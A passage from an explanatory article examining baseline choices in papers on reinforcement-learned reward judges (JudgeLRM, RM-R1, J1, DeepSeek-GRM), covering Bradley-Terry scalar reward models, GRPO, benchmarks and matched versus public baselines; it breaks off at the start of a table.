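# Baseline choice in papers claiming that reinforcement-learned judges beat scalar reward models

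## What is being compared, and what would make the comparison fair?

Companies train chat assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Errors in the reward model pass into the assistant, so researchers also test reward models on their own, using comparisons whose correct answers they already know.

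A classical reward model scores an answer with a single number. Since April 2025, several groups have trained language models to write out their reasoning before judging, using reinforcement learning to strengthen reasoning that ends in a correct verdict. Four papers established this approach: *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the National University of Singapore; *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents DeepSeek-GRM, from the AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University; *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), from a group based mostly at the University of Illinois; and *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta. All four report that their judges beat the baselines, the rival models used for comparison. How much such a lead means depends on the choice of baselines, which can differ from the new judge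 in half a dozen ways besides the training method.

### Preference pairs and scalar reward models

Reinforcement-learned judges and scalar reward models both work from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the better answer. Chen, Li and colleagues write a pair as (x, y_a, y_b, l), where x is the prompt, y_a and y_b are the answers, and l is either a or b. If the prompt is "How many days does February have in a leap year?", answer A is "29" and answer B is "28", then the label is a. Most pairs are less clear-cut. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, point out that accuracy on several older collections of human labels tops out between 60 and 70% because the raters disagree. Other collections avoid this problem by pairing a correct solution with one that contains a mistake.

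A scalar reward model starts as a copy of a language model. The developer replaces the last layers, which turn the model's internal state into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), with a linear layer that has a single output. Given a prompt and one answer, the reward model returns one number, the score.

No rater can say what the score of an answer ought to be. A label fixes only which of two scores should be higher. The Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns that ordering into something trainable by converting two scores into a probability. Let c be the score of the chosen (better) answer and d the score of the rejected one. The probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer is then

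P = exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(d)).

Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the negative logarithm of P. Dividing top and bottom by exp(c) gives the usual form of the loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(d − c)).

Suppose the model gives "29" a score of 1.2 and "28" a score of 0.4. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.4) is 1.49, so P = 3.32 / 4.81 = 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, P would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. The training signal is proportional to 1 − P, so it is a little more than twice as strong for the misjudged pair as for the correctly judged one (0.69 against 0.31). The loss depends only on the difference d − c, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. At test time, the model gets the pair right whenever the better answer has the higher score, however small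 the margin.

### Generative judges, with and without reinforcement learning

A generative judge keeps the language model's ordinary output layers and writes its judgment as text, from which a few lines of code extract the verdict. The text may be a single letter, a pair of scores, or several paragraphs of reasoning that end in one or the other. RM-R1 and the main J1 models end by choosing between the two answers, while JudgeLRM and DeepSeek-GRM end by scoring each answer from 1 to 10. Any instruction-tuned model can serve as a generative judge with the right prompt and no further training. Liu and colleagues also distinguish an intermediate type, the semi-scalar model, which writes a critique that an added layer then turns into a number.

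The way to train a generative judge that takes the least compute is supervised fine-tuning on the verdict alone. The developer shows the model a preference pair and trains it to output the correct letter without any reasoning. The resulting answer-only supervised judge is closer to a scalar reward model than its text output suggests. If the next token can only be A or B, the probability of A is exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(v)), where u and v are the model's raw outputs for the two letters, and the training loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. But the judge computes u and v in a single pass over both answers, whereas a scalar model usually computes its scores c and d in two separate passes, one for each answer.

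A reinforcement-learned judge writes its reasoning before its verdict. Preference data contain only labels, with no reasoning to imitate, so the developer lets the model generate its own reasoning and grades the verdict. All four papers do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. For each preference pair, the current model generates several complete judgments, and each earns a reward that depends on whether its verdict matches the label. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each judgment's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes every token of the above-average judgments more likely and every token of the below-average ones less likely. To keep training stable, it caps the size of each step and penalizes drifting far from the starting model. Proximal Policy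 Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, needs an additional model of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead.

If three judgments in a group of four, the size DeepSeek-GRM uses, are correct, and the reward is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct judgment then gets a normalised reward of +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. Rewards of 1 and 0, which J1 uses, give the same normalised values. If all four judgments are correct, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the average and the pair contributes no reward signal. Very easy pairs therefore add little, and Liu and colleagues removed from their reinforcement-learning data the pairs that a smaller model had judged correctly in all three attempts.

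The papers use different rewards. RM-R1 receives +1 or −1 for its verdict only. Whitehouse and colleagues add a reward that J1 receives only when it judges the same pair correctly in both orders of presentation. Chen, Hu and colleagues also reward correct formatting and scores close to the reference scores. In every case, the reward's only information about the pair comes from the label, and a scalar reward model can learn from the same labels, which makes a like-for-like comparison possible.

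### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks recur in this literature. Each contains prompts with answers that its makers have already ranked, and a model's score is the share it ranks correctly.

RewardBench is the oldest of these benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 pairs in four sections: ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning, which mostly involves telling working code from buggy code and correct mathematics from incorrect. The four sections count equally in the final score, so each of the 358 chat pairs counts four times as much as each of the 1,431 reasoning pairs. The original score also includes, at half weight, a fifth section drawn from older test sets. Liu and colleagues leave that section out, so RewardBench averages from different papers may not cover the same material. Small models were already scoring 100% on some subsets in 2024. *RewardBench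 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences in content without being swayed by style. It evaluates nearly 40 reward models and reports that even the best struggled to stay above chance when style favored the worse response.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 49 real-world scenarios, divided between helpfulness and harmlessness. It includes both ordinary pairs of answers and a best-of-N test, in which the model must rank the best of several answers above all the others.

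Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two halves that measure rather different abilities. Frick, Li and colleagues chose its tasks to predict how good an assistant becomes after training with a given reward model (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024). The Preference half consists of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous models. The Correctness half uses questions with checkable answers, from mathematics and science exams to programming tasks and tests of instruction-following. Whitehouse and colleagues report 10,200 pairs in the Preference half, while *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports 16,038, perhaps because one count excludes ties or other votes.

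*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang, Montgomery et al., 2024) collects difficult response pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with labels that reflect objective correctness. It reports that many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing.

Guessing scores 50% on pairs, so a model at 60% is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. The chance score is lower on RMB's best-of-N items, where the usual procedure compares the best answer with each of the others separately and gives credit only if every comparison is right. With three answers, a judge that flips a coin for each comparison succeeds 25% of the time, while a scalar model that assigns random scores succeeds 33% of the time because its three scores form a consistent ranking.

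The other rule is position-consistent accuracy, which Whitehouse and colleagues use on JudgeBench. A pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders of presentation. A coin-flipping judge scores 25%, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Order cannot affect a scalar model that scores each answer separately, so its position-consistent accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy, and chance is 50%. A score of 45% on JudgeBench is therefore well above chance for a judge but below chance for a scalar model.

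### What the four papers claim

Chen, Hu and colleagues claim that the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM beats DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, by 2.79% in F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and that JudgeLRM models consistently beat judges trained by supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues claim that DeepSeek-GRM outperforms existing methods and models on several reward-model benchmarks without severe weaknesses in particular domains. Chen, Li and colleagues claim that RM-R1, averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, beats GPT-4o and much larger open models, including a 70-billion-parameter scalar model, by up to 4.9%. Whitehouse and colleagues claim that J1, trained at 8 and 70 billion parameters, outperforms all existing models of the same size, including models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

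The papers make different kinds of claims. J1's claim compares models of the same size, while RM-R1's emphasizes that the models RM-R1 beat were larger. DeepSeek-GRM's claim covers "methods" and "models" in one phrase, though a method and a finished model need different tests. JudgeLRM's claim is not about scalar reward models, since the paper lists none among its baselines, and its two test sets, JudgeLM and PandaLM, are not among the five benchmarks above.

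### What a baseline can share with the judge

The base model is the pretrained or instruction-tuned model from which training starts, and it probably matters more than leaderboard readers assume. A reward model learns most of what it needs to spot a wrong proof or a buggy function before it is trained on preference pairs. In their 2024 survey, Lambert and colleagues found that only large models and models built on Llama 3, then Meta's newest, did well on RewardBench's hard chat and reasoning sections. A judge that starts from a 2025 model and a scalar model that starts from a 2024 one differ in training method and also by a year of progress in pretraining.

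Parameter count is the easiest property to check, but it can mislead because scalar reward models often have not improved reliably with size. The best open model in that 2024 survey, ArmoRM, had 8 billion parameters and scored 89.0 on RewardBench, ahead of a 34-billion model at 81.4 and a 70-billion one at 76.1. Chen, Li and colleagues themselves observe that in the InternLM2 and Skywork families of scalar models, the smaller version outscores the larger. A judge's win over a 70-billion-parameter scalar model therefore means little until one knows how that model compares with good scalar models of the judge's own size.

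Training pairs differ in number and quality. J1 was trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs, and DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning used 237,000 items. Whitehouse and colleagues report that ArmoRM used a million pairs. If a judge wins with fewer pairs, its method may be efficient, or its pairs may be cleaner or closer to the benchmark's. Only a baseline trained on the same pairs can distinguish these explanations.

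Some judges also receive supervision that labels don't contain. Chen, Li and colleagues asked stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write reasoning that justified the correct label for several thousand pairs, and trained RM-R1 to reproduce that text before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-GRM likewise began with critiques generated by a larger DeepSeek model. This step, known as distillation, transfers some of the teacher's knowledge of what makes an answer good. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so it can't learn to reproduce the text, and no choice of pairs can fully cancel the judge's advantage. Comparing the judge with a scalar model trained on labels alone is legitimate if the teacher is considered part of the new method, but any lead is then due to distillation and reinforcement learning together. Isolating the effect of reinforcement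 learning requires comparing the final judge with the same judge after distillation but before reinforcement learning.

Models also differ in whether they see one answer at a time or both. Most scalar models are pointwise, meaning they score each answer without seeing the other. Pairwise judges read both and can check one against the other, for example by finding the line where two derivations diverge. This is an advantage in a test made of pairs, but it has nothing to do with reasoning or reinforcement learning. Scalar models can have it too. PairRM, an older design that Liu and colleagues retrained as a baseline, takes both answers and outputs one number whose sign indicates which is better. However, a model with pairwise input cannot rate a single answer, and its verdict may flip when the answers are swapped.

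Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek-GRM pointwise because it gives each answer its own score, but the model receives all the answers in one prompt and can compare them as it writes. The pointwise version of J1 receives only one answer at a time, as an ordinary scalar reward model does. Comparing against a scalar model that scores each answer separately is therefore fair for this version of J1 but favors DeepSeek-GRM.

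The two kinds of model differ most in compute per judgment. A scalar model processes each answer once. A generative judge generates its reasoning token by token, up to 2,048 tokens in JudgeLRM's training setup, and the best reported results for DeepSeek-GRM and J1 come from combining 32 sampled judgments per input. Such voting doesn't help an ordinary scalar model, which returns the same score every time. Liu and colleagues concede that generative reward models are far less efficient than scalar ones of the same size. The compute used for 32 written judgments could instead go to a larger scalar model, or to averaging several scalar models from separate training runs. A table that sets a 32-vote judge beside a single pass of a scalar model therefore compares different amounts of compute as well as different methods. The judge's single-judgment score is a fairer comparison with a scalar baseline,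 though it still favors the judge, which uses more compute even for one judgment.

### Two questions that need two baselines

A researcher deciding how to train the next reward model wants to know whether reinforcement-learned reasoning beats the Bradley-Terry loss, other things being equal. That requires a matched baseline, which is a scalar reward model with the same base model, size and training pairs as the judge, so that the training method is the main difference left. An engineer who needs a reward model now wants the most accurate released model, regardless of why it is accurate. The right comparison for the engineer is the strongest public baseline, the best-scoring model available at the time, whatever its size, base model or data.

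The choice of scalar baseline can change which method appears better. In an invented example, a team takes a new 14-billion-parameter model, trains a judge on 50,000 pairs by reinforcement learning, and reaches 82% on a benchmark. The best scalar model yet released, which another group built on an older base, reaches 79%, so the team correctly reports a 3-point lead. Then somebody trains a scalar model on the team's own base model and 50,000 pairs, and it reaches 83%. The judge was the best model available at its release, but its training method was slightly worse than the old one. A second team, working with a small base model and few pairs, trains a judge that loses to the best released scalar model but beats a scalar model trained on the same base and pairs.

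| Invented accuracy, % | Judge | Matched scalar model | Strongest public scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 82 | 83 | 79 |
| Second team | 78 | 74 | 85 |

The second team's method beats the scalar method by 4 points, but its model trails the best public one by 7, so there is no reason to use it. For both teams, the judge's lead over the public model equals its lead over the matched scalar model plus the matched model's lead over the public one. That gives −1 + 4 = 3 for the first team and 4 − 11 = −7 for the second. The first term is the effect of the method, and the second combines the effects of base model, size, data and everything else. A paper that compares its judge only with public models reports just the sum, so readers can't work out either term.

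An answer-only supervised judge trained from the same base model on the same pairs is also a useful matched baseline, because it too sees both answers together. If the reinforcement-learned judge beats it, the reasoning, or the training that produced it, probably helped. But this does not show that the reinforcement-learned judge beats a scalar model, since the answer-only judge may be weaker than a scalar model trained on the same pairs.

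Matched baselines have a weakness too, because the people who train them usually want them to lose. A scalar model needs its own learning rate, its own number of passes over the data and sometimes its own cleaning of the pairs, but a team that spends months tuning its judge may spend only an afternoon on the baseline. Using identical settings for both would also be unfair, because settings that suit one kind of training can work badly for the other. Public models were at least built by people who wanted them to do well, so a matched scalar model that scores far below public ones of similar size and age deserves suspicion before anyone credits the gap to the judge's method.

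Which scalar model is strongest depends on the date and the benchmark. New scalar models appear every few months, so the best one available when a paper's experiments began may be outdated by publication. In the 2024 survey by Lambert and colleagues, ArmoRM had the best overall score by more than 3 points, but FsfairX, another 8-billion-parameter scalar model, beat it on ordinary chat by 99.4 to 96.9. ArmoRM would therefore have been the wrong baseline for a judge tested only on chat.

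## What did JudgeLRM compare against?

JudgeLRM's evaluation contains no scalar reward model. Its matched baseline is a set of supervised judges that the team trained from the same base models on the same data.

### Training data and reward

Chen, Hu and colleagues built JudgeLRM by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning alone, with no distillation beforehand. The training data came from JudgeLM, an earlier project that collected 100,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 10. JudgeLRM ends its reasoning with two scores on the same scale. Training made one pass through the data and capped prompts at 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for long answers.

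For a question from a user who wants an ex-boyfriend back, GPT-4 scored the two answers 8 and 4, and the 3B JudgeLRM scored them 7 and 3. That output earns a reward of 3.8 out of a possible 4.2: 1 point for correct formatting, 2 for putting the answers in the right order, 0.6 because the two scores are off by no more than 2 in total, and 0.2 because the gap between them is at least as wide as GPT-4's. A well-formatted output with the answers in the wrong order earns −0.5.

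GPT-4's scores give JudgeLRM more information than a preference label would, because the label would be the same for scores of 8 and 4 as for 8 and 7. When the team removed the rewards for scores close to GPT-4's and for wide gaps between the two answers' scores, the 7B judge's agreement with human labels fell from 78.28% to 75.78%. A scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss would not use this extra information, although a developer could train one to predict the scores directly.

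### Agreement, F1 and ties

JudgeLRM reports results on two test sets. JudgeLM's has 5,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4, which also labelled the training data, so a high score there means the judge imitates GPT-4 well. PandaLM's has about 1,000 pairs, which human annotators marked as a win for either answer or a tie. Its answers come from early open models such as LLaMA-7B and OPT-7B, and some of the differences are obvious. In one pair about US history, one answer repeats the same few sentences and the other lists dated events.

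Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the label. Each of the three possible verdicts has its own F1. For "tie", precision is the share of the judge's tie verdicts that are right, recall is the share of true ties that the judge finds, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, so ties count for a third of it however rare they are.

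About 10% of PandaLM's pairs are ties, which is enough for agreement and macro F1 to rank judges differently. In an invented test of 100 pairs, each side wins 45 and the other 10 are ties. Judge X never declares a tie and gets 40 of the 45 right on each side, so its agreement is 80%, but its F1 for ties is zero and its macro F1 is only 56%. Judge Y gets 36 right on each side and 6 of the 10 ties, and it wrongly calls 6 other pairs ties. Its agreement is 78%, 2 points lower than X's, but its macro F1 is 72%, 16 points higher. A training method that only teaches a model when to declare a tie can therefore produce a large gain in macro F1.

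### The baselines

Chen, Hu and colleagues sort their baselines into three classes: general-purpose models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1), older supervised judges (Auto-J, PandaLM, and JudgeLM at 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters), and the two Qwen models before and after supervised training on JudgeLM's data.

JudgeLRM copied several of its baseline scores from the original papers, including GPT-4's. It reports 66.47% agreement between GPT-4 and PandaLM's human labels, compared with 68.50% for the untrained Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4 is well ahead on F1 (61.80 against 51.57), but its agreement score is a weak baseline because an untrained 3B model can beat it, and the abstract's claim that JudgeLRM-3B surpasses GPT-4 depends on that score.

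The older judges have a different problem, their age. JudgeLM-7B was trained on the same data as JudgeLRM-7B but started from an earlier base model. Its agreement on PandaLM is 65.07%, 13.2 points below JudgeLRM-7B. The supervised Qwen2.5-7B judge scores 73.57%, which is 8.5 points above JudgeLM-7B, also a supervised judge, and 4.7 points below JudgeLRM-7B. Nearly two thirds of JudgeLRM-7B's lead over JudgeLM-7B therefore has nothing to do with reinforcement learning.

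### The matched comparison

The supervised Qwen judges have the same base model, size and training pairs as JudgeLRM. They write their two scores and then a short explanation, so, like an answer-only supervised judge, they give a verdict without reasoning first.

| Test set and size | Agreement: supervised | Agreement: JudgeLRM | Gain | F1: supervised | F1: JudgeLRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
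| JudgeLM, 3B | 83.58 | 83.72 | 0.14 | 75.05 | 84.61 | 9.56 |
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.00 | 83.74 | 1.74 | 83.06 | 84.73 | 1.67 |
| PandaLM, 3B | 70.57 | 77.68 | 7.11 | 66.10 | 72.12 | 6.02 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 73.57 | 78.28 | 4.71 | 67.98 | 75.05 | 7.07 |

JudgeLRM does better in all eight comparisons. Its average gain in agreement is 3.4 points, nearly all of it from PandaLM, the set with human labels. The two methods score almost the same against GPT-4's labels.

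The supervised 3B judge agrees with GPT-4 more often than the supervised 7B judge does, yet its F1 is 8 points lower. The most likely cause is that the team computed the averages differently for the 3B judge. On JudgeLM, the printed F1 for the supervised 7B judge and for JudgeLRM at both sizes is exactly what the F1 formula gives for the printed precision and recall. For the supervised 3B judge, the formula gives 75.68 but the table has 75.05, the kind of mismatch that comes from computing F1 for each verdict and then averaging. If the rows do mix two kinds of F1, the 9.56-point F1 gain isn't a like-for-like comparison, and the 0.14-point gain in agreement is the better guide.

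JudgeLRM reports in its introduction an average F1 gain of 8.14% over supervised models of the same size, but this doesn't match the table. The four gains in the table average 6.08 points, or 8.6% when each is taken as a percentage of the supervised score. Comparing the mean F1 of the two groups gives 8.3%. The reported figure is close enough to these two percentages that it may come from an earlier version of the results. Leaving out the doubtful 3B row on JudgeLM lowers the average gain to 4.9 points.

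The supervised 7B judge may also be undertrained. JudgeLM's supervised judges improve with size on this test, from 81.11% at 7B to 84.33% at 13B and 89.03% at 33B, so a supervised Qwen judge that gets worse between 3B and 7B looks like a training run that went badly. If it had matched the 3B judge, JudgeLRM's lead at 7B would have been about 0.2 points instead of 1.74. The JudgeLRM paper's implementation details give learning rates only for JudgeLRM.

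The PandaLM gains are larger and harder to dismiss, but ties complicate them too. An appendix reports results with tied pairs removed and any tie the judge declares counted as a vote for the first answer. JudgeLRM-7B's lead over the untrained Qwen2.5-7B then drops from 14.3 points of agreement to 9.1. The table omits the supervised judges, so it doesn't show how the 4.7-point lead over them would change, though it would probably shrink. On the American history pair, the supervised judge scored both answers 5 although all three annotators preferred the list of events, while JudgeLRM scored them 2 and 9.

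Chen, Hu and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the remaining gain is due to reasoning. They divided PandaLM pairs into five categories by subject and asked GPT-4 how much reasoning each judgment required. In office productivity, where 7% of pairs needed reasoning, JudgeLRM-7B and the supervised judge had the same F1. In entertainment and media, where 29% did, JudgeLRM led by 4.5 points, and the other three categories fall in between. Five data points are weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if reasoning helped. The gain in every category is also smaller than the 7.07 points for the whole test, another sign that macro F1 depends heavily on how the pairs are grouped.

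### Larger judges and DeepSeek-R1

JudgeLRM-7B doesn't have the highest agreement on either test set. On JudgeLM, its agreement is 83.74%, and the supervised JudgeLM-13B and JudgeLM-33B both score higher, the larger by more than 5 points. But JudgeLM-33B has a lower F1 than JudgeLRM-7B (82.64 against 84.73), so which of the two ranks higher depends on the metric. On PandaLM, JudgeLRM-7B agrees with the human labels more often than JudgeLM-33B does (78.28% against 75.18%). Large supervised judges seem to learn to imitate GPT-4 more closely without agreeing more with humans.

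JudgeLRM's headline claim is that it beats DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. On PandaLM, DeepSeek-R1 has slightly higher agreement than JudgeLRM-7B (78.67% against 78.28%), while JudgeLRM-7B has higher F1 (75.05 against 72.48). The F1 gap is 2.57 points, or 3.5% in relative terms, and neither figure matches the 2.79% in the abstract. Without tied pairs, JudgeLRM-7B leads on both metrics, but only by 0.09 points of F1 and 0.08 points of agreement, which is less than one pair out of some 900. These results are better described as a 7B model equalling DeepSeek-R1 than beating it, and that is still a good result.

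### JudgeLRM beside scalar reward models

Scalar reward models almost never give tied scores, so one would have fitted awkwardly into these tests. JudgeLRM could still have tested one on the tie-free version of PandaLM, and several good scalar models were already public. Chen, Li and colleagues made the comparison a month later, when they included JudgeLRM in RM-R1's table of baselines. They reran the baselines with public weights, including JudgeLRM.

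| Accuracy, % | JudgeLRM | RM-R1, 7B | Skywork-Reward, 8B (scalar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 75.2 | 85.2 | 92.5 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| RMB | 53.1 | 66.4 | 69.3 |
| Average | 64.3 | 73.9 | 77.3 |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is a scalar model about the same size as JudgeLRM. RM-R1's table gives the model's average as 77.5, though its three scores average 77.3. Either way it beats JudgeLRM by 13 points, and every other scalar model in the table also averages higher than JudgeLRM. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA paper on another reinforcement-learned judge, reports the same four figures for JudgeLRM and identifies it as the 7B version. It took its choice of baselines from RM-R1 and probably copied the scores too, so its table is not an independent check.

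JudgeLRM's defenders could reply that it wasn't built for this. It learned to score chat answers as GPT-4 would, on short prompts, and had no training pairs that compared a correct proof with a subtly flawed one. The detailed scores support this. On RewardBench's ordinary chat section, JudgeLRM gets 92.9%, 3 points behind the Skywork model, but it falls 23 points behind on reasoning and 31 on the harder chat questions. On RMB, it trails by 8 points on ordinary helpfulness pairs and by 26 on the stricter best-of-N version.

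GPT-4's labels may also have held it back. Chen, Hu and colleagues print an example from PandaLM in which GPT-4 judges x = 2 to be a correct solution of x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. Substituting 2 gives −20, and the real solution is 4. A judge trained on labels from such a model can learn its preferences in chat answers more easily than it can learn which solutions are right.

RM-R1's 7B model partly tests this defence, because it starts from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was distilled from stronger models, then trained on about 64,000 preference pairs from chat, safety, mathematics and code, and it averages 73.9. Different training of the same base model therefore closes roughly 10 of the 13 points between JudgeLRM and the Skywork model. Data, distillation and prompt format all changed at once, so it's unclear which mattered most. The remaining 3 points don't measure the scalar method's advantage,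 because the Skywork model has a different base and was trained on different pairs.

JudgeLRM beats some of the scalar models on RM-Bench's hard items, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. It scores 54.8% on these items, against 46.6% for the 8B Skywork model and 44.8% for INF-ORM, a 70B model with the best average of any scalar model in the table. Two other scalar models do as well or slightly better, with a 27B Skywork model at 54.9% and the 340B Nemotron-4 at 56.1%. On the easy items, where style favors the better answer, JudgeLRM trails the 8B Skywork model by 16 points. JudgeLRM may be less influenced by style, or it may just be noisier, which would pull both scores toward 50%. But noise alone would not move a score past 50%, so it can't fully explain why JudgeLRM scores above 50% on the hard items while the 8B Skywork model and INF-ORM score below.

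JudgeLRM-7B is still sensitive to answer order. When Chen, Hu and colleagues swapped the two answers in JudgeLM pairs, it gave a consistent verdict 84.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the untrained model and 85.8% for GPT-4.

None of these papers includes a scalar reward model trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on JudgeLM's 100,000 pairs. Such a model would share JudgeLRM's base model, training data and labeller, so comparing the two on PandaLM with ties removed would show whether JudgeLRM's written reasoning improves its judgments enough to justify the extra computation.

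## What did RM-R1 compare against?

Unlike JudgeLRM, RM-R1 includes scalar reward models in its results table. It compares against nine models that other groups had released, ranging from 7 to 340 billion parameters. Chen, Li and colleagues did not train a scalar model themselves, on Qwen2.5-32B or any other base, so the paper has no matched scalar baseline. The closest baseline is an answer-only supervised judge.

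### The recipe

The first family of RM-R1 judges starts from Qwen2.5-Instruct at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, each model learned to imitate about 8,700 reasoning traces, covering roughly 12% of the training pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts. About a quarter were wrong, mostly on the harder chat questions, and o3 rewrote those using the faulty draft and the correct verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues used Claude first because it focused more on safety, while o3 did better on hard questions but tended to put helpfulness first.

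RM-R1 then trained each model with GRPO on about 64,000 pairs, with the model writing seven judgments per pair, each up to 8,192 tokens long. RM-R1 prompts the judge to first classify each request as a chat or reasoning task. For chat, the judge writes a list of weighted criteria and grades both answers against them. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself, then checks both answers against its solution.

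Reinforcement learning worked less well without the distillation step, especially on chat. In one ablation, reinforcement learning alone lowered the instruct model's accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat section from 95.8% to 92.5%. An example in the paper suggests why. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and one answer lists eleven without comment while the other explains seven. The judge trained without distillation chose relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity as its criteria and picked the longer list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%, and picked the explained answer, objecting that "vision loss" is not typical of the disease. Eye damage is in fact a well-known complication, so RM-R1 reached the labelled verdict partly for a bad reason. The reward would not have penalized this, because it depends only on the verdict.

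The second family starts from Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, using about 800,000 examples. RM-R1 trained them with reinforcement learning on the full set of pairs, without first training them on the Claude and o3 traces, and used a shorter prompt requesting only a verdict in a fixed format. The 32B model from this family has the highest average in the paper, 81.5, just ahead of the 32B Instruct version at 81.2. At 7B, the Instruct model scores 73.9 and the DeepSeek-distilled model 69.2.

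### The Skywork pairs and the 30% left out

RM-R1's training set has 72,146 pairs. Three quarters of them, 54,146, come from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2, a public collection that the Skywork team built for training scalar reward models. Another 8,000 each contain working code and a deliberately buggy version, and the other 10,000 are mathematics pairs from Math-DPO-10K. About two thirds of the set is mathematics, code or other reasoning.

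The Skywork collection originally had about 80,000 pairs. Chen, Li and colleagues removed the entire magpie_ultra subset, roughly 30% of the collection, because the rejected answer in every pair contained a marker that opens a turn in a chat transcript, and the preferred answer never did. The rejected answers also tended to run over several turns, while the preferred ones had a single turn. A model could therefore get every pair in the subset right by looking for the marker, without reading the mathematics or code that most of the subset was about.

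This matters for the baselines too, because the strongest scalar model in the table was trained on a version of the same collection. Both it and RM-R1 trained on the 54,000 retained Skywork pairs. RM-R1 also had 18,000 pairs on code and mathematics, while the scalar model apparently had the defective subset, since its documentation doesn't mention removing it. If that model learned from the subset to look for a marker that never appears in benchmarks, its useful training set on mathematics and code was much smaller than its size suggests. RM-R1's biggest gains over the scalar models are in mathematics and code, and cleaner data could explain part of them. Training one scalar model with the subset and one without it would show how much.

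### The scalar baselines

The strongest of the nine is INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which averages 78.8 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. INF, the company that released it, trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the Skywork pairs. GPT-4o rated the preferred answer in each pair as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and INF multiplied the pair's ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by a number that depended on the rating. INF first used 1, 2 and 3, then found that 1, 3 and 10 worked better. With those numbers, a misjudged "much better" pair adds ten times as much loss as an equally misjudged "slightly better" pair. INF then trained two models, which scored 94.3 and 94.4 on RewardBench, and averaged their weights to get a model that scored 95.1.

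Like RM-R1, INF-ORM had help from a stronger model, but it got only one rating per pair, while RM-R1 got pages of reasoning for some pairs. RewardBench is the only benchmark on INF's model card, so the team may have tuned the model toward it.

INF-ORM was a reasonable choice for the strongest public baseline. *Amulet* (2025), a paper on using language models as juries for long conversations, reported that INF-ORM still topped the RewardBench leaderboard in May 2025, the month RM-R1 appeared. The RM-R1 paper's baselines also improved between editions. The RewardBench table in an earlier edition included only three scalar models, the best of which was Nemotron-4-340B at 92.0, and listed the 32B Instruct version of RM-R1 at 92.9. That model's scores on the four sections average 91.4, which is the figure in the current edition. The current table also includes the Skywork models and INF-ORM, which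 all score higher than RM-R1 on RewardBench.

The second-best scalar model is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, at 77.5. It has two releases, and RM-R1's table probably lists the older one. The table gives a RewardBench score of 92.5, while INF's copy of the December 2024 leaderboard gives 93.1 for the newer release, v0.2. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes v0.2 as built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on the 80,000 Skywork pairs. For the 27B Skywork model, the score in RM-R1's table is 93.8, which matches the first release in INF's copy; v0.2 has 94.3. These differences are small, but Chen, Li and colleagues flag the Skywork models' RewardBench scores for possible data contamination, meaning that test items may have leaked into training. INF describes the v0.2 data as decontaminated, so the newer releases, which were already public, would have been cleaner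 baselines.

None of the nine scalar models is built on Qwen2.5. Besides Llama 3.1, the bases include Gemma 2, Mistral, InternLM2 and Nemotron-4.

### Where the lead over INF-ORM comes from

The best RM-R1 model scores 2.7 points higher than INF-ORM on average. It scores lower on two of the three benchmarks but much higher on the third.

| Accuracy, % | INF-ORM, 70B | RM-R1 32B, DeepSeek-distilled | Lead | RM-R1 32B, Instruct | Lead |
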